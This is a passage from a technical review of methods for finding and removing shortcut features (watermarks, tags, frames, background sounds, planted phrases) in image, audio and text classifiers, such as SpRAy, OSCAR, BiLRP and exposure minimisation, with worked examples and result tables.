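| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, or a watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | A computer-drawn lid, always from the same angle on a white background |
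| Stole | The head of a mannequin |
| Swimming trunks | A man's upper body |

To find which groups contributed most to a class's score, Anders and colleagues removed one group at a time and recalculated τ. For swimming trunks, they divided the heatmaps into 32 groups. The two that contributed most contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the group with male upper bodies came third. A reviewer who had looked only at the top group would have approved the class. Both legitimate and illegitimate strategies can produce distinct groups, so a person still has to judge whether each group's strategy is legitimate.

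That decision isn't always easy. Anders and colleagues also treat the pattern of cuts in pictures of jigsaw puzzles as an artefact, though they note that in many of these pictures the cuts are the only feature that defines the class, since the rest may show, for example, a panda. One could reasonably argue that a classifier should use the cuts, and that the confounder is at most a particular cutting pattern that recurs in many of the pictures.

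A suspicious group doesn't prove that the network depends on the shared feature either. Anders and colleagues inserted several of the artefacts into every validation picture from 100 classes. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse. The small watermark from the cartons had only a slight effect, as did the watermark from the garbage trucks, which surprised the researchers. The groups had shown the reviewers which artefacts to test, but without the tests the reviewers might have spent time correcting a dependence that hardly mattered.

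Searching for outliers in the network's internal activations, without using heatmaps, can miss a shortcut. Anders and colleagues tried this with a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset. The method they used, which flags samples that lie far out along the direction in which the activations vary most, identified the pictures with the patch no better than chance. It worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes, so that the patch was the only reason to call the picture an aeroplane. A confounder normally appears alongside the real object, so the pictures that contain it are not outliers in the same way. This result rules out one alternative to clustering heatmaps but does not show that clustering would have found the patch.

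### Using the groups to label pictures

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, identifying which training pictures contain the confounder. Many methods for correcting a model need this information, but datasets rarely include it.

They used five sets of pictures, each with two classes and one confounder. From each of four sets, they made two versions with 1,000 training and validation pictures each, split evenly between the classes. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the confounder and 98% of the other did not, so each class contained ten exceptions. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the confounder, but only ten pictures in the other did. The fifth set, microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, was too small for this, so they used it as it was. They trained a network on each of the nine resulting datasets and clustered its heatmaps separately for each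 class.

For each group of ten, the table shows how many pictures SpRAy assigned to it and how many of those belonged there.

| Task | Confounder | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 10 assigned, 10 correct; 11 assigned, 9 correct | 9 assigned, 9 correct |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 30 assigned, 6 correct; 12 assigned, 7 correct | No usable labels |
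| Blond or not | Gender of the person | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | No usable labels for one class; 11 assigned, 8 correct for the other | 11 assigned, 9 correct |

For the follicles, where the confounder was size, between 63% and 97% of the labels in each group were correct. Overall, SpRAy provided complete, usable labels for five of the nine datasets, and the labels were consistently accurate only for the artificial squares.

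The watermark result is the most worrying, because a watermark is the standard example of a confounder that SpRAy can find. The networks had learned the shortcut, since in both versions the network got fewer than 8% of the test pictures right in its worst group. However, the watermark was present in every picture and varied only in opacity, so there was no clear division between pictures of the kind a tag creates when it is either present or absent. The networks that classified hair colour depended less on their confounder, gender, which also involves many features, such as beards and make-up, that need not produce one recognisable pattern.

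Some of the failures would have been useful discoveries for an auditor who didn't already know which features to look for. In the cancer pictures, SpRAy separated a few images with a black bar across part of them, which appeared in only one class. In the pictures of blond and non-blond people, it often grouped the heatmaps by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as errors because they were looking for the colour cast in the first set and gender in the second. But a conspicuous minor artefact can also hide a more important one, as the black bar hid the colour cast.

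Errors in the labels from SpRAy made the corrections less effective in most cases. One correction method retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. It raised the average accuracy across the follicle groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with the true labels, but only to 76.1% with the labels from SpRAy.

### How much depends on the analyst

Finding the groups also took manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four algorithms that group heatmaps automatically, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They instead mapped the heatmaps with t-SNE and a similar technique, UMAP, and outlined the groups by hand. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to split the largest one into several pieces, which could lead an analyst to see strategies that don't exist. They recommend looking at several maps together.

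The most important choice was where in the network to compute the attributions. Relevance propagation can stop at a hidden layer, which gives a score for each hidden neuron instead of each pixel. People can't view these scores as an image, but a computer can cluster them. For the squares, an early layer separated bright from dark backgrounds much better than a late one. For the other datasets with usable labels, one of the last layers usually worked best. Anders and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where the grey border on mountain bike images stood out most at the input, while the upper bodies stood out most at an intermediate layer.

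An auditor who already knows the confounder can keep changing the layer and the settings until the right groups appear, but someone looking for an unknown confounder doesn't know which groups are right. Delzer and Bender question whether a practitioner without their prior knowledge could have reproduced some of their groups. Their accuracy figures are therefore probably optimistic for an audit, although their test was also unusually hard because most of the small groups had only ten pictures. They used only one type of network, and other types might give different results.

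### Which shortcuts form a group?

Clustering can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut leaves similar marks on many heatmaps, and for pixel-level heatmaps, "similar" means "in the same place". Suppose two heatmaps each have one unit of relevance, all of it on a watermark that fits inside a single grid cell. The Euclidean distance between the heatmaps is 0 if the watermark is in the same cell in both, and √2 if it isn't, however far apart the cells are. Real heatmaps are more blurred, so small shifts matter less, but a watermark that appears in random places may still not form a cluster. Attributions from a hidden layer can help, because deeper layers respond more to what is in the picture than to exactly where it is.

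The group also has to be large enough. In the example with six heatmaps, the two tag heatmaps linked only to each other. The actual procedure gives every heatmap at least k links. With k = 3, both tag heatmaps would also have linked to horse heatmaps, and the two groups would have merged. A group with k members or fewer can't be separate, however distinctive its heatmaps are, because each member has fewer than k others to link to within the group. A larger group can be separate, but only if its heatmaps resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

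More data makes a rare shortcut easier to find by clustering, provided that the additional pictures include more examples of it. If a coloured patch appears in 1.5% of a class, a class of 400 pictures contains about six examples. With k at 6, these can't form a separate group. A class of 4,000 pictures contains about 60 examples, while k rises only to 8. If none of the additional pictures contain the patch, the number of relevant heatmaps stays the same while the rest of the class grows.

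## Which other dataset-wide analyses help, and what do they miss?

Other analyses of explanations across a whole dataset summarise a class differently from clustering, or score something more meaningful than a pixel.

### Averaging heatmaps

The simplest method is to average the heatmaps of a class. This produces one picture, which takes a few seconds to inspect however large the dataset is.

Suppose that 2% of the images in a class contain a tag, which receives 80% of the relevance in those images, and that the other images have no relevance in that place. The tag's share of the average heatmap is

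0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

or 1.6%. If the tag covers 2% of the picture, it would get 2% even if the relevance were spread evenly over the whole picture. The average heatmap therefore gives no hint of the shortcut, although the tag dominates every prediction in which it appears. With a prevalence of 20%, the tag's share would be 16%, eight times its share of the area.

Averaging heatmaps can reveal a spurious cue, although Bhatt and colleagues reject the practice, writing about the company with 100 million frames of drivers that "aggregating pixel attributions is meaningless". In Lapuschkin and colleagues' average heatmap of the horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier, the relevance is concentrated at the bottom and bottom left, where the copyright tag is. In the neural network's average heatmap, it is around the centre.

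Averaging worked for the horses because the tag is common and always in about the same place. The researchers gave all the heatmaps the same proportions before averaging them, so that the corners of portrait and landscape pictures lined up. Averaging is less suited to a feature like a driver's mouth, which has no such fixed position. Even for the horses, the average shows only that something low in the picture matters. A reviewer who didn't know about the tag might have thought the classifier relied on grass or hurdles.

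Averaging can also hide legitimate differences. The neural network's average heatmap for ships highlights only the centre of the picture, although the network recognises different ships by different parts.

One remedy is to measure where relevance falls relative to the object. PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object, so Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside them, then averaged this ratio over each class. The Fisher vector classifier had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which means it relied heavily on their surroundings. The neural network had much lower ratios for most classes, with exceptions such as chairs and sofas, which often appear together.

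The ratio doesn't depend on which corner a tag is in, but averaging it over a class can still hide a rare tag. Suppose the ratio is 0.25 for ordinary pictures and 4 for tagged ones. The class average is 1 if 20% of the pictures have the tag, but only about 0.33 if 2% do.

### Comparing three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace the average with a ranking and add a statistical test. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model relies on an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as a person's sex. It compares three models:

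- The test model is the one under audit. For example, it might classify hair colour after training on photographs in which almost all the blond people are women.
- The baseline model learns the same task from data in which hair colour and gender are roughly unrelated.
- The attribute model learns to predict gender from the balanced data.

If the test model uses gender as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble the attribute model's in ways that the baseline model's do not.

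OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same set of regions and ranks the regions by average attribution, with 1 for the most important. The model's rank profile lists each region's median rank over all test images.

Two profiles could be similar simply because all three models respond to the middle of the face. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the baseline can account for. If r with two subscripts is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models, the partial correlation is

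(r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5. If r_TA is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the baseline accounts for all the similarity. If r_TA is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.87.

To test whether such a value could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles correlate as strongly. It also resamples the test images with replacement 10,000 times to calculate a confidence interval.

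Achara and colleagues applied the method to hair colour in photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They trained the test models on data in which the label almost always went with the person's sex. In the photographs and X-rays, 50 of 10,000 training images were exceptions. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As they raised the share of exceptions in steps to 40%, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs.

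They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the networks' internal features. For one type of network trained on the photographs, it predicted gender almost as well from the baseline model's features as from the test model's. The baseline model therefore contained information about gender, although it depended on that information less than the test model did. OSCAR's correlations did capture this difference.

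OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. For one network that classified hair colour, giving these regions less weight and the task-related regions more raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. With randomly rearranged maps, accuracy in that group stayed at 21% on average. For the X-rays, the same correction made one network slightly better and another slightly worse, so the evidence that the highlighted regions matter is much weaker for those images.

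The p-values from shuffling are probably too small, because shuffling treats the regions as interchangeable when neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. This is especially likely here because the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse grid of scores and enlarges it to the size of the image. The confidence intervals don't have this problem, because they come from resampling images.

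OSCAR also assumes that a region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is reasonable for cropped faces and aligned brain scans but not for holiday photographs. The baseline need not be completely free of the shortcut, but sharing it would hide part of the similarity. Training a baseline requires enough exceptions to the shortcut to balance the data, and the researchers couldn't fully balance the brain scans. An auditor with balanced, labelled data can also measure accuracy separately for each group, which revealed the problem in these experiments. OSCAR's main added benefit is showing where in the image the shortcut might be.

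OSCAR is unsuitable for detecting most tags because it uses the median. If a corner becomes the most important region in the 2% of images with a tag, its median rank across the dataset moves only from the 50th to the 49th percentile of its ranks in the other images. If 20% of images have the tag, it moves to about the 37th. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss shortcuts confined to part of a dataset. It is better suited to an attribute such as sex, which can affect every image.

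### Grouping pictures by what the network responds to

A bird feeder can appear anywhere in a photograph, so averages and rankings of regions are unlikely to reveal it. Concept-based analysis looks for recurring features that affect the output, such as objects, textures or sounds, wherever they occur.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) analyses the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Each of the layer's 2,048 neurons contributes to the score for a class. For the hummingbird class, for example, the method lists these contributions for every training picture, then uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most between pictures. If some of the pictures contain a feeder, the neurons that respond to feeders will tend to vary together and form a component.

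The score f for the class can then be split exactly:

f(x) = f̄ + Σₗ αₗ(x)

Here f̄ is the average score of the class's training pictures, and αₗ(x) is the amount component l adds to the score of picture x. If the average is 10 and a picture scores 12, the feeder component might have added 3 and the others together subtracted 1.

To show what a component represents, the method starts with a plain grey image and alters it within a fixed limit to make αₗ as large as possible. If the result shows a feeder without a bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the class. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature harmful. They used an adversarially robust network, trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise at this step.

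For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated images the network classified most confidently. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image and the five training pictures with the highest αₗ, along with their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated image mainly showed something that didn't belong to the class.
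- All five training pictures showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, compared with 553 hours for the review of random heatmaps. The researcher made 10,000 judgements at 4.5 seconds each and marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Nobody rechecked the components the researcher had not marked, so the second review could remove false alarms but not recover missed shortcuts.

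The feeder was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. Other finds included graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

### Testing the components on real pictures

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a suspected feature without the class object. They ranked the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by αₗ and searched Flickr where necessary. They found pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds that the robust network and three ordinary ones all classified as hummingbirds. The networks made this mistake even in some pictures with a bee on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

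They assembled 75 such pictures for each of 100 features into a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. A classifier's score is how often it assigns the class a higher probability on a real picture of that class than on a picture with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust network scored 0.63 on average. ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, scored 0.80 when trained only on the usual ImageNet data and 0.91 when first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the confounders.

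These scores help compare classifiers, but they don't show how often such errors occur in practice, because a picture could enter the dataset only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it. A smaller check avoided this selection by collecting ten pictures each of feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags without using any network's predictions. The robust network labelled six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the canals as gondolas, and seven of the flags as flagpoles.

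The method can miss both very rare and very common confounders. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variation is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. At 1.5% prevalence, this is about a ninth of its value at 15%, so a rare feature may not be among the 128 components. At 100% it is zero, because the feature doesn't distinguish any picture from the others. The third condition for marking a component also excludes most confounders that lie on the object.

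A comparison with an earlier search of ImageNet suggests how much each method can miss. The earlier researchers inspected the five most important neurons for each class and, with looser criteria, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. But they found none for hummingbirds, because the five neurons for that class all responded to similar pictures, and none for 45 of the other classes in Spurious ImageNet.

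### Naming the sounds behind a prediction

Whoever judges these components still has to work out what the pictures have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) leaves this step to language models.

Their system divides a recording into 100-millisecond segments and silences different combinations to find which segments affect the classifier's output. It keeps the most important 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, each describe what remains. Another language model then condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips from a class into five concepts. The system keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

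To test the system, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise five sounds: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they trained one classifier on data in which every clip of that sound also contained a particular background sound, such as laughter with applause. They then tested this classifier on clips with and without the background. Each score in the table is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all other sounds.

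| Target and background | Score with background | Score without background | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

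The drop in score was statistically significant for every pair except the dog and clock, so four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The system clearly identified the shortcut for three of them, but for the birds it found only "continuous sound". One audio-language model had correctly suggested wind, but the vote meant to remove errors discarded that answer because the other models had not suggested it.

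Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning the system never named the planted background for a classifier that hadn't learned to use it. But an auditor who doesn't know what was planted would also have to sort through the other concepts the system names. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, these included "beep" and "explosion". The researchers attribute "explosion" to misinterpreted clapping and "beep" to music that the system had cut into short pieces. A person would have to listen to the clips to find this out.

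The planted backgrounds also appeared in every training clip of the target class. The system can only identify a concept that recurs in several descriptions. If a background appears in 2% of clips, a random sample of 30 has only a 12% chance of including at least two clips with it. At 20%, the chance is 99%. The language model is also told to discard concepts that appear in more than one class, so the system could miss a confounder that two classes share.

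### Defining concepts in the input

DictXAI, which Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, defines the concepts before explaining the model. The user supplies a dictionary of patterns, which may be strokes learned from images, waves defined by a formula, or measurements of pure substances. The method writes each input x as a weighted sum of a few patterns dⱼ, plus a remainder d₀:

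x = d₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Because the remainder makes the sum exact, the classifier's output doesn't change. An attribution method can then score patterns instead of pixels. One option is to subtract a pattern and measure how much the output falls:

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − aⱼ dⱼ)

Averaging makes more sense for these scores than for pixels, because a pattern means the same thing in every input. Schnake and colleagues demonstrated this with a 95% accurate network that classified electrocardiograms by the duration of the QRS complex, the spike that accompanies the contraction of the heart's main chambers. They used 300,000 wave patterns with known positions and widths, and averaged the scores over 200 recordings per class. The averages suggested that the network detected long complexes and output "short" whenever it didn't find one. The researchers therefore predicted that noise obscuring the long complexes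 would shift the output towards "short", and when they tested this, moderate noise did. The fault is dangerous, though it doesn't involve a confounder.

They also tested DictXAI on a planted shortcut, a watermark added to every training image of the handwritten digit 6. They removed the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the watermark and retrained the network. In the test images, the watermark appeared equally often on every digit. With three kinds of watermark, accuracy was highest after removing between 1% and 5.8% of the patterns, and was then at most 0.7 percentage points below that of a network trained on clean images.

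This shows that the dictionary can separate a watermark from a digit, but not that DictXAI can discover an unknown one. The researchers used a mask of the watermark's location to choose which patterns to remove. They had also learned the dictionary from the same images, where every 6 had the watermark, so there were plenty of examples of it. If a dictionary has no suitable pattern for a confounder, some of the confounder ends up in the remainder. A high score for the remainder would then suggest that something was missing, but would not identify it.

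The current version also requires inputs of a fixed size, and Schnake and colleagues warn that the number of patterns needed can grow exponentially with input size. The handwritten digit images have only 784 pixels, so the results may not hold for ordinary photographs.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Confounders it can find | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heatmap | Images with matching positions | Common ones in a fixed place | A lead |
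| OSCAR | Matching positions, labels for the suspected attribute, two reference models | An attribute chosen in advance that affects most images | A statistical test and a map |
| Neural principal components | A robust network, 45 seconds of human judgement per class | Unknown objects or textures, in any position | A lead, with example pictures |
| Recurring audio concepts | Seven language models, a person to check the concepts | Unknown sounds that are common in a class | A lead, in words |
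| DictXAI | A suitable dictionary, a person to interpret the scores | Patterns that the dictionary can represent | A lead, with the pattern itself |

OSCAR is the only one of these methods that produces a statistical result, and only for one attribute. A low correlation for sex doesn't show whether the classifier uses a hospital tag. OSCAR's p-value is also based on the similarity between models' heatmaps, not on the attribute's effect on the predictions.

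None of the methods gives a general limit on undetected shortcuts, because nobody knows how often they miss one. An auditor who wants such a limit still needs a random sample of individual heatmaps and the rule of three.

Neural principal components have the best evidence for finding unknown confounders in photographs, since the researchers used real pictures without the class object to confirm many of the confounders they found. The results are also easy to test. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on feeders can collect pictures of feeders and run the classifier on them, while someone with only a bright corner in an average heatmap must first find out what is in that corner.

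## What if none of the available inputs contains the confounder?

An aggregate analysis can only group strategies that the data trigger. Toy models A and B, which differ only in their response to a copyright tag, produce the same heatmap for every picture without a tag. If no available picture has a tag, SpRAy finds the same links, eigenvalues and groups for both models. Averaging, or any other calculation that uses only the heatmaps, also gives the same result for both.

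Unlike the toy models, networks that learn a shortcut in ordinary training may leave traces of it in such heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues found such traces, but their detector needed reference models with the same confounder.

### Models trained on data the user never sees

Many developers adapt a model that someone else has trained, using a much smaller dataset that may lack the confounder. Auditing the model on its own training data would usually avoid this problem, but *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) points out that modern models often learn from closed or very large datasets, so outsiders can hardly obtain the exact training data. BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight*, an article from a Berlin research institute, gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate beaches with the animals that live there and labels a cow on a beach a seal. A user who has no photographs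 of beaches will not discover this.

Many of these pretrained models learn without class labels. They turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training makes the lists for related pictures similar. A developer then fits a simple classifier to the representations. Any number of classifiers can use the same pretrained model and share its shortcuts.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts in four widely used models. CLIP learned to match internet pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version adapted to medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same photograph.

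These models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between two pictures instead. If Φₖ(x) is the kth number in the representation of picture x, the similarity of x and x′ is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, applies relevance propagation to each of these numbers in both pictures and multiplies the results. If a patch in one picture has relevance 2 for a certain number and a patch in the other has relevance 3, that number adds 6 to the pair's score. The totals show which pairs of patches make the pictures similar.

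The researchers used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 detector from two collections of chest X-rays, one with only negative scans and a smaller one with both positive and negative scans. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. On the smaller collection alone, it was 75.2%, and the detector wrongly flagged 40% of its negative scans. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to text printed on them. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, which calls such pretrained models a "single point of failure".

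CLIP itself relied on a logo in the corner when it represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people in the background of fish pictures and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested classifiers built on each model. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, alongside that of an ordinary supervised network.

| Model | Trucks, original pictures | Trucks, logo added to every picture | Fish, original pictures | Fish, only pictures with people |
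|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other models' accuracy by less than one. The results for fish are less clear. The supervised network also lost two points, so the pictures with people may be harder to classify. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to the training methods. For example, text and faces help to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies them.

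Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised the model's accuracy on trucks with the logo to 85.0%. But the researchers already knew that text was the problem because they had examined pictures that contained it. BiLRP multiplies a factor from each picture in a pair, so a text feature that is inactive in either picture adds nothing to the score. A hospital whose scans have no printed text would therefore see no sign of this shortcut.

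Every available input may instead contain the confounder. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a system that detects faulty products by comparing pictures of them with pictures of sound ones. The system relied partly on fine pixel noise that a crude method of shrinking the pictures had left in every available picture. With a better shrinking method, the system missed 26% of faulty products, up from 4%.

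### An experiment with the confounder withheld

Linhardt and colleagues measured how much damage a shortcut can do when the user's data don't reveal it. They took networks with known shortcuts and gave an imaginary user up to 700 pictures per class, all correctly classified and none with the confounder. They assumed the user would approve the explanation for every picture. They then tested the networks on two versions of a set of new pictures, one with the confounder in no picture and one with it in every picture, whatever its class.

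| Task | Affected class | Confounder | Prevalence in that class | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (modified MNIST) | 8 | Three-pixel mark in the corner | 70% | 60,000 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Melanocytic nevus | Coloured patch | 1.5% | 22,797 |
| Carton against crate, envelope or packet (ImageNet) | Carton | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | 1.2 million |
| Mountain bike against tandem (ImageNet) | Mountain bike | Grey frame | 2.8% | 1.2 million |

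The confounder lowered accuracy in every task. The digit network lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when every digit had the mark. Accuracy falls linearly with the share of inputs that contain the confounder, so if a tenth of the digits had the mark, the loss would be about 3%.

The user could not have detected this loss in the clean data, even by inspecting all 7,000 heatmaps, 700 for each of ten digits. If those pictures were a random sample and none showed a problem, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.04% on the share with visible reliance. That limit would be correct for unmarked digits, but it would not apply to the marked digits the network might receive later.

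The effect was larger in a test with film reviews. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in a training set. The resulting classifier labelled 92.4% of ordinary reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when every review ended with that sentence.

### Damping what the clean data never used

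Linhardt and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require finding the shortcut. The user keeps the strategies the network uses on the clean data and weakens everything else. They call this exposure minimisation because it reduces the network's exposure to features that nobody has checked.

The method multiplies the activation a of each neuron by a fixed factor c between 0 and 1. Two aims determine the factor. The explanations for the clean pictures should stay much as they were, since the user has approved them. The network should also respond as little as possible if the neuron becomes active on a new input. With E for the average over the clean data and λ for the weight of the second aim, the method minimises

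(1 − c)² E[a²] + λc²

The first term grows as the explanations move away from the approved ones, and the second grows with the network's sensitivity to the neuron. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

(This simple form assumes that the neuron's activation is independent of what the rest of the network does with it.)

In this example, model B's score is 2h + 3t and λ is 0.1. Half of the clean pictures show a horse. The table also includes a third neuron, which detects foals and is active in 1% of clean pictures.

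| Neuron | Activation on clean pictures | E[a²] | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse detector | 1 in half of them | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Tag detector | 0 in all of them | 0 | 0 |
| Foal detector | 1 in 1% of them | 0.01 | 0.09 |

After damping, a horse scores 2 × 0.83, or about 1.67, which is still above the threshold of 1. A car with a tag scores 0 instead of 3, so the classifier no longer labels it a horse. The method removed the shortcut even though nobody knew about the tag. But it also removed 91% of the foal detector's effect, because a useful feature that rarely appears in the clean data looks much like an unwanted one.

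In a real network, one neuron often responds to several features. Suppose two neurons rise and fall together whenever a horse appears, while a tag raises one and lowers the other. Both are active on the clean data, so damping them separately does little to reduce the tag's effect. But the difference between them stays constant on the clean data. A variant called PCA-EGEM uses principal component analysis to find such combinations and damps them instead of single neurons. In further tests on digits, PCA-EGEM dealt with blurring, colour shifts, missing parts of digits and the mark in the corner, whereas the basic method worked well only for the mark.

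The user still has to choose how strongly to damp. Ideally, this choice would depend on how much the model still relies on the confounder, but the user can't measure that. Linhardt and colleagues used the strongest damping that reduced accuracy on clean validation pictures by no more than 5%, and they suggest a limit between 1% and 5%. No limit in that range guarantees that the shortcut is removed. With the 5% limit, PCA-EGEM lost about 4% of accuracy on the digits, though it could have removed the shortcut without any loss.

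### Where damping helped and where it didn't

On the digits, damping almost closed the gap between marked and unmarked pictures, but ordinary retraining on the clean data also worked well. The skin lesions are a better test. PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on pictures with the coloured patch by more than ten percentage points and preserved accuracy on clean pictures, although the network still relied on the patch somewhat. Retraining improved accuracy only on the clean pictures. When the available data lack a confounder, retraining on them does little to penalise the network's response to it.

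PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method for the cartons, except in the comparison with envelopes, where retraining did better. For the film reviews, PCA-EGEM reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1% but raised accuracy on reviews with the added sentence from 50% to 88.8%.

In the mountain bike task, none of the methods improved accuracy on pictures with the grey frame. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had only a small effect on the original network, so the loss of useful features outweighed any benefit. Each ImageNet task had only about 100 different test pictures, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. A user with only clean data can see the harm from damping but not any benefit, and can't tell whether the model is more like the one for skin lesions or the one for mountain bikes.

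Linhardt and colleagues' experiment with celebrity portraits shows more clearly what damping can remove. They took a classifier for blond hair and selected 200 pictures of each class whose heatmaps lay mostly on the hair. After using these pictures to damp the network, they found that the original had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair. The damped network detected more of the blond people among men and among people with neckties or goatees, but fewer among people in hats and in blurred pictures. Where a hat or blurring obscured the hair, the original network probably relied on features such as make-up, which are only loosely related to hair colour but still help to predict it.

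Linhardt and colleagues also suggest monitoring when the original and damped models disagree after deployment. This seems useful even to someone who doesn't trust the damped model's answers. When the first tagged car arrives, B labels it a horse and the damped version does not, so a person can check that picture. The two models may also disagree about foals, which would cause some false alarms.

### Inserting a suspected confounder

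An auditor can create the missing input with an insertion test, which adds the suspected confounder to a clean input. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the copyright tag into a picture of a car, and Linhardt and colleagues did the same kind of test on whole test sets. To test a whole model, the auditor adds the confounder to clean inputs from every class and counts how many predictions change.

The test needs pictures from every class, because adding a tag that counts as evidence for "horse" won't change the label of a picture the model already labels "horse". A test on horse pictures alone could therefore miss the shortcut.

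The insertion should also leave the rest of the input intact. A frame pasted over a photograph may hide part of the bicycle, and the model may then fail for a legitimate reason. Linhardt and colleagues therefore shrank each photograph to fit inside the frame. They also removed the background from the carton watermark and made it partly transparent before pasting it.

An auditor who has no naturally tagged pictures can still use insertion tests to support a statistical claim about one confounder. If the auditor adds the tag to 300 randomly chosen pictures and no label changes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that this tag, inserted in this way, would change the label of at most about 1% of such pictures.

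But the auditor has to guess the confounder. The repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues propose also require a guess, because someone must choose what to vary. Thinking of the right candidate is harder than testing it, since testing 1,000 candidates on 300 pictures each takes only 300,000 pairs of predictions. An auditor could list watermarks, frames, printed text and hospital tags, all of which have been confounders before, but would be unlikely to think of plain strips above and below an aeroplane.

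The film reviews show how specific the guess may have to be. The classifier reads "unrefined" in several pieces and responded mainly to one of them, "fine". When Linhardt and colleagues repeated the training with "But that's just my opinion", no shortcut developed. Someone who tested the original classifier with that sentence might therefore have missed the shortcut.

### Letting a generator propose the changes

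The auditor doesn't have to name the confounder if a generative model can produce it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a picture and a class that the classifier did not assign to it. A generator based on a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, then makes small, realistic changes to the picture until the classifier assigns that class.

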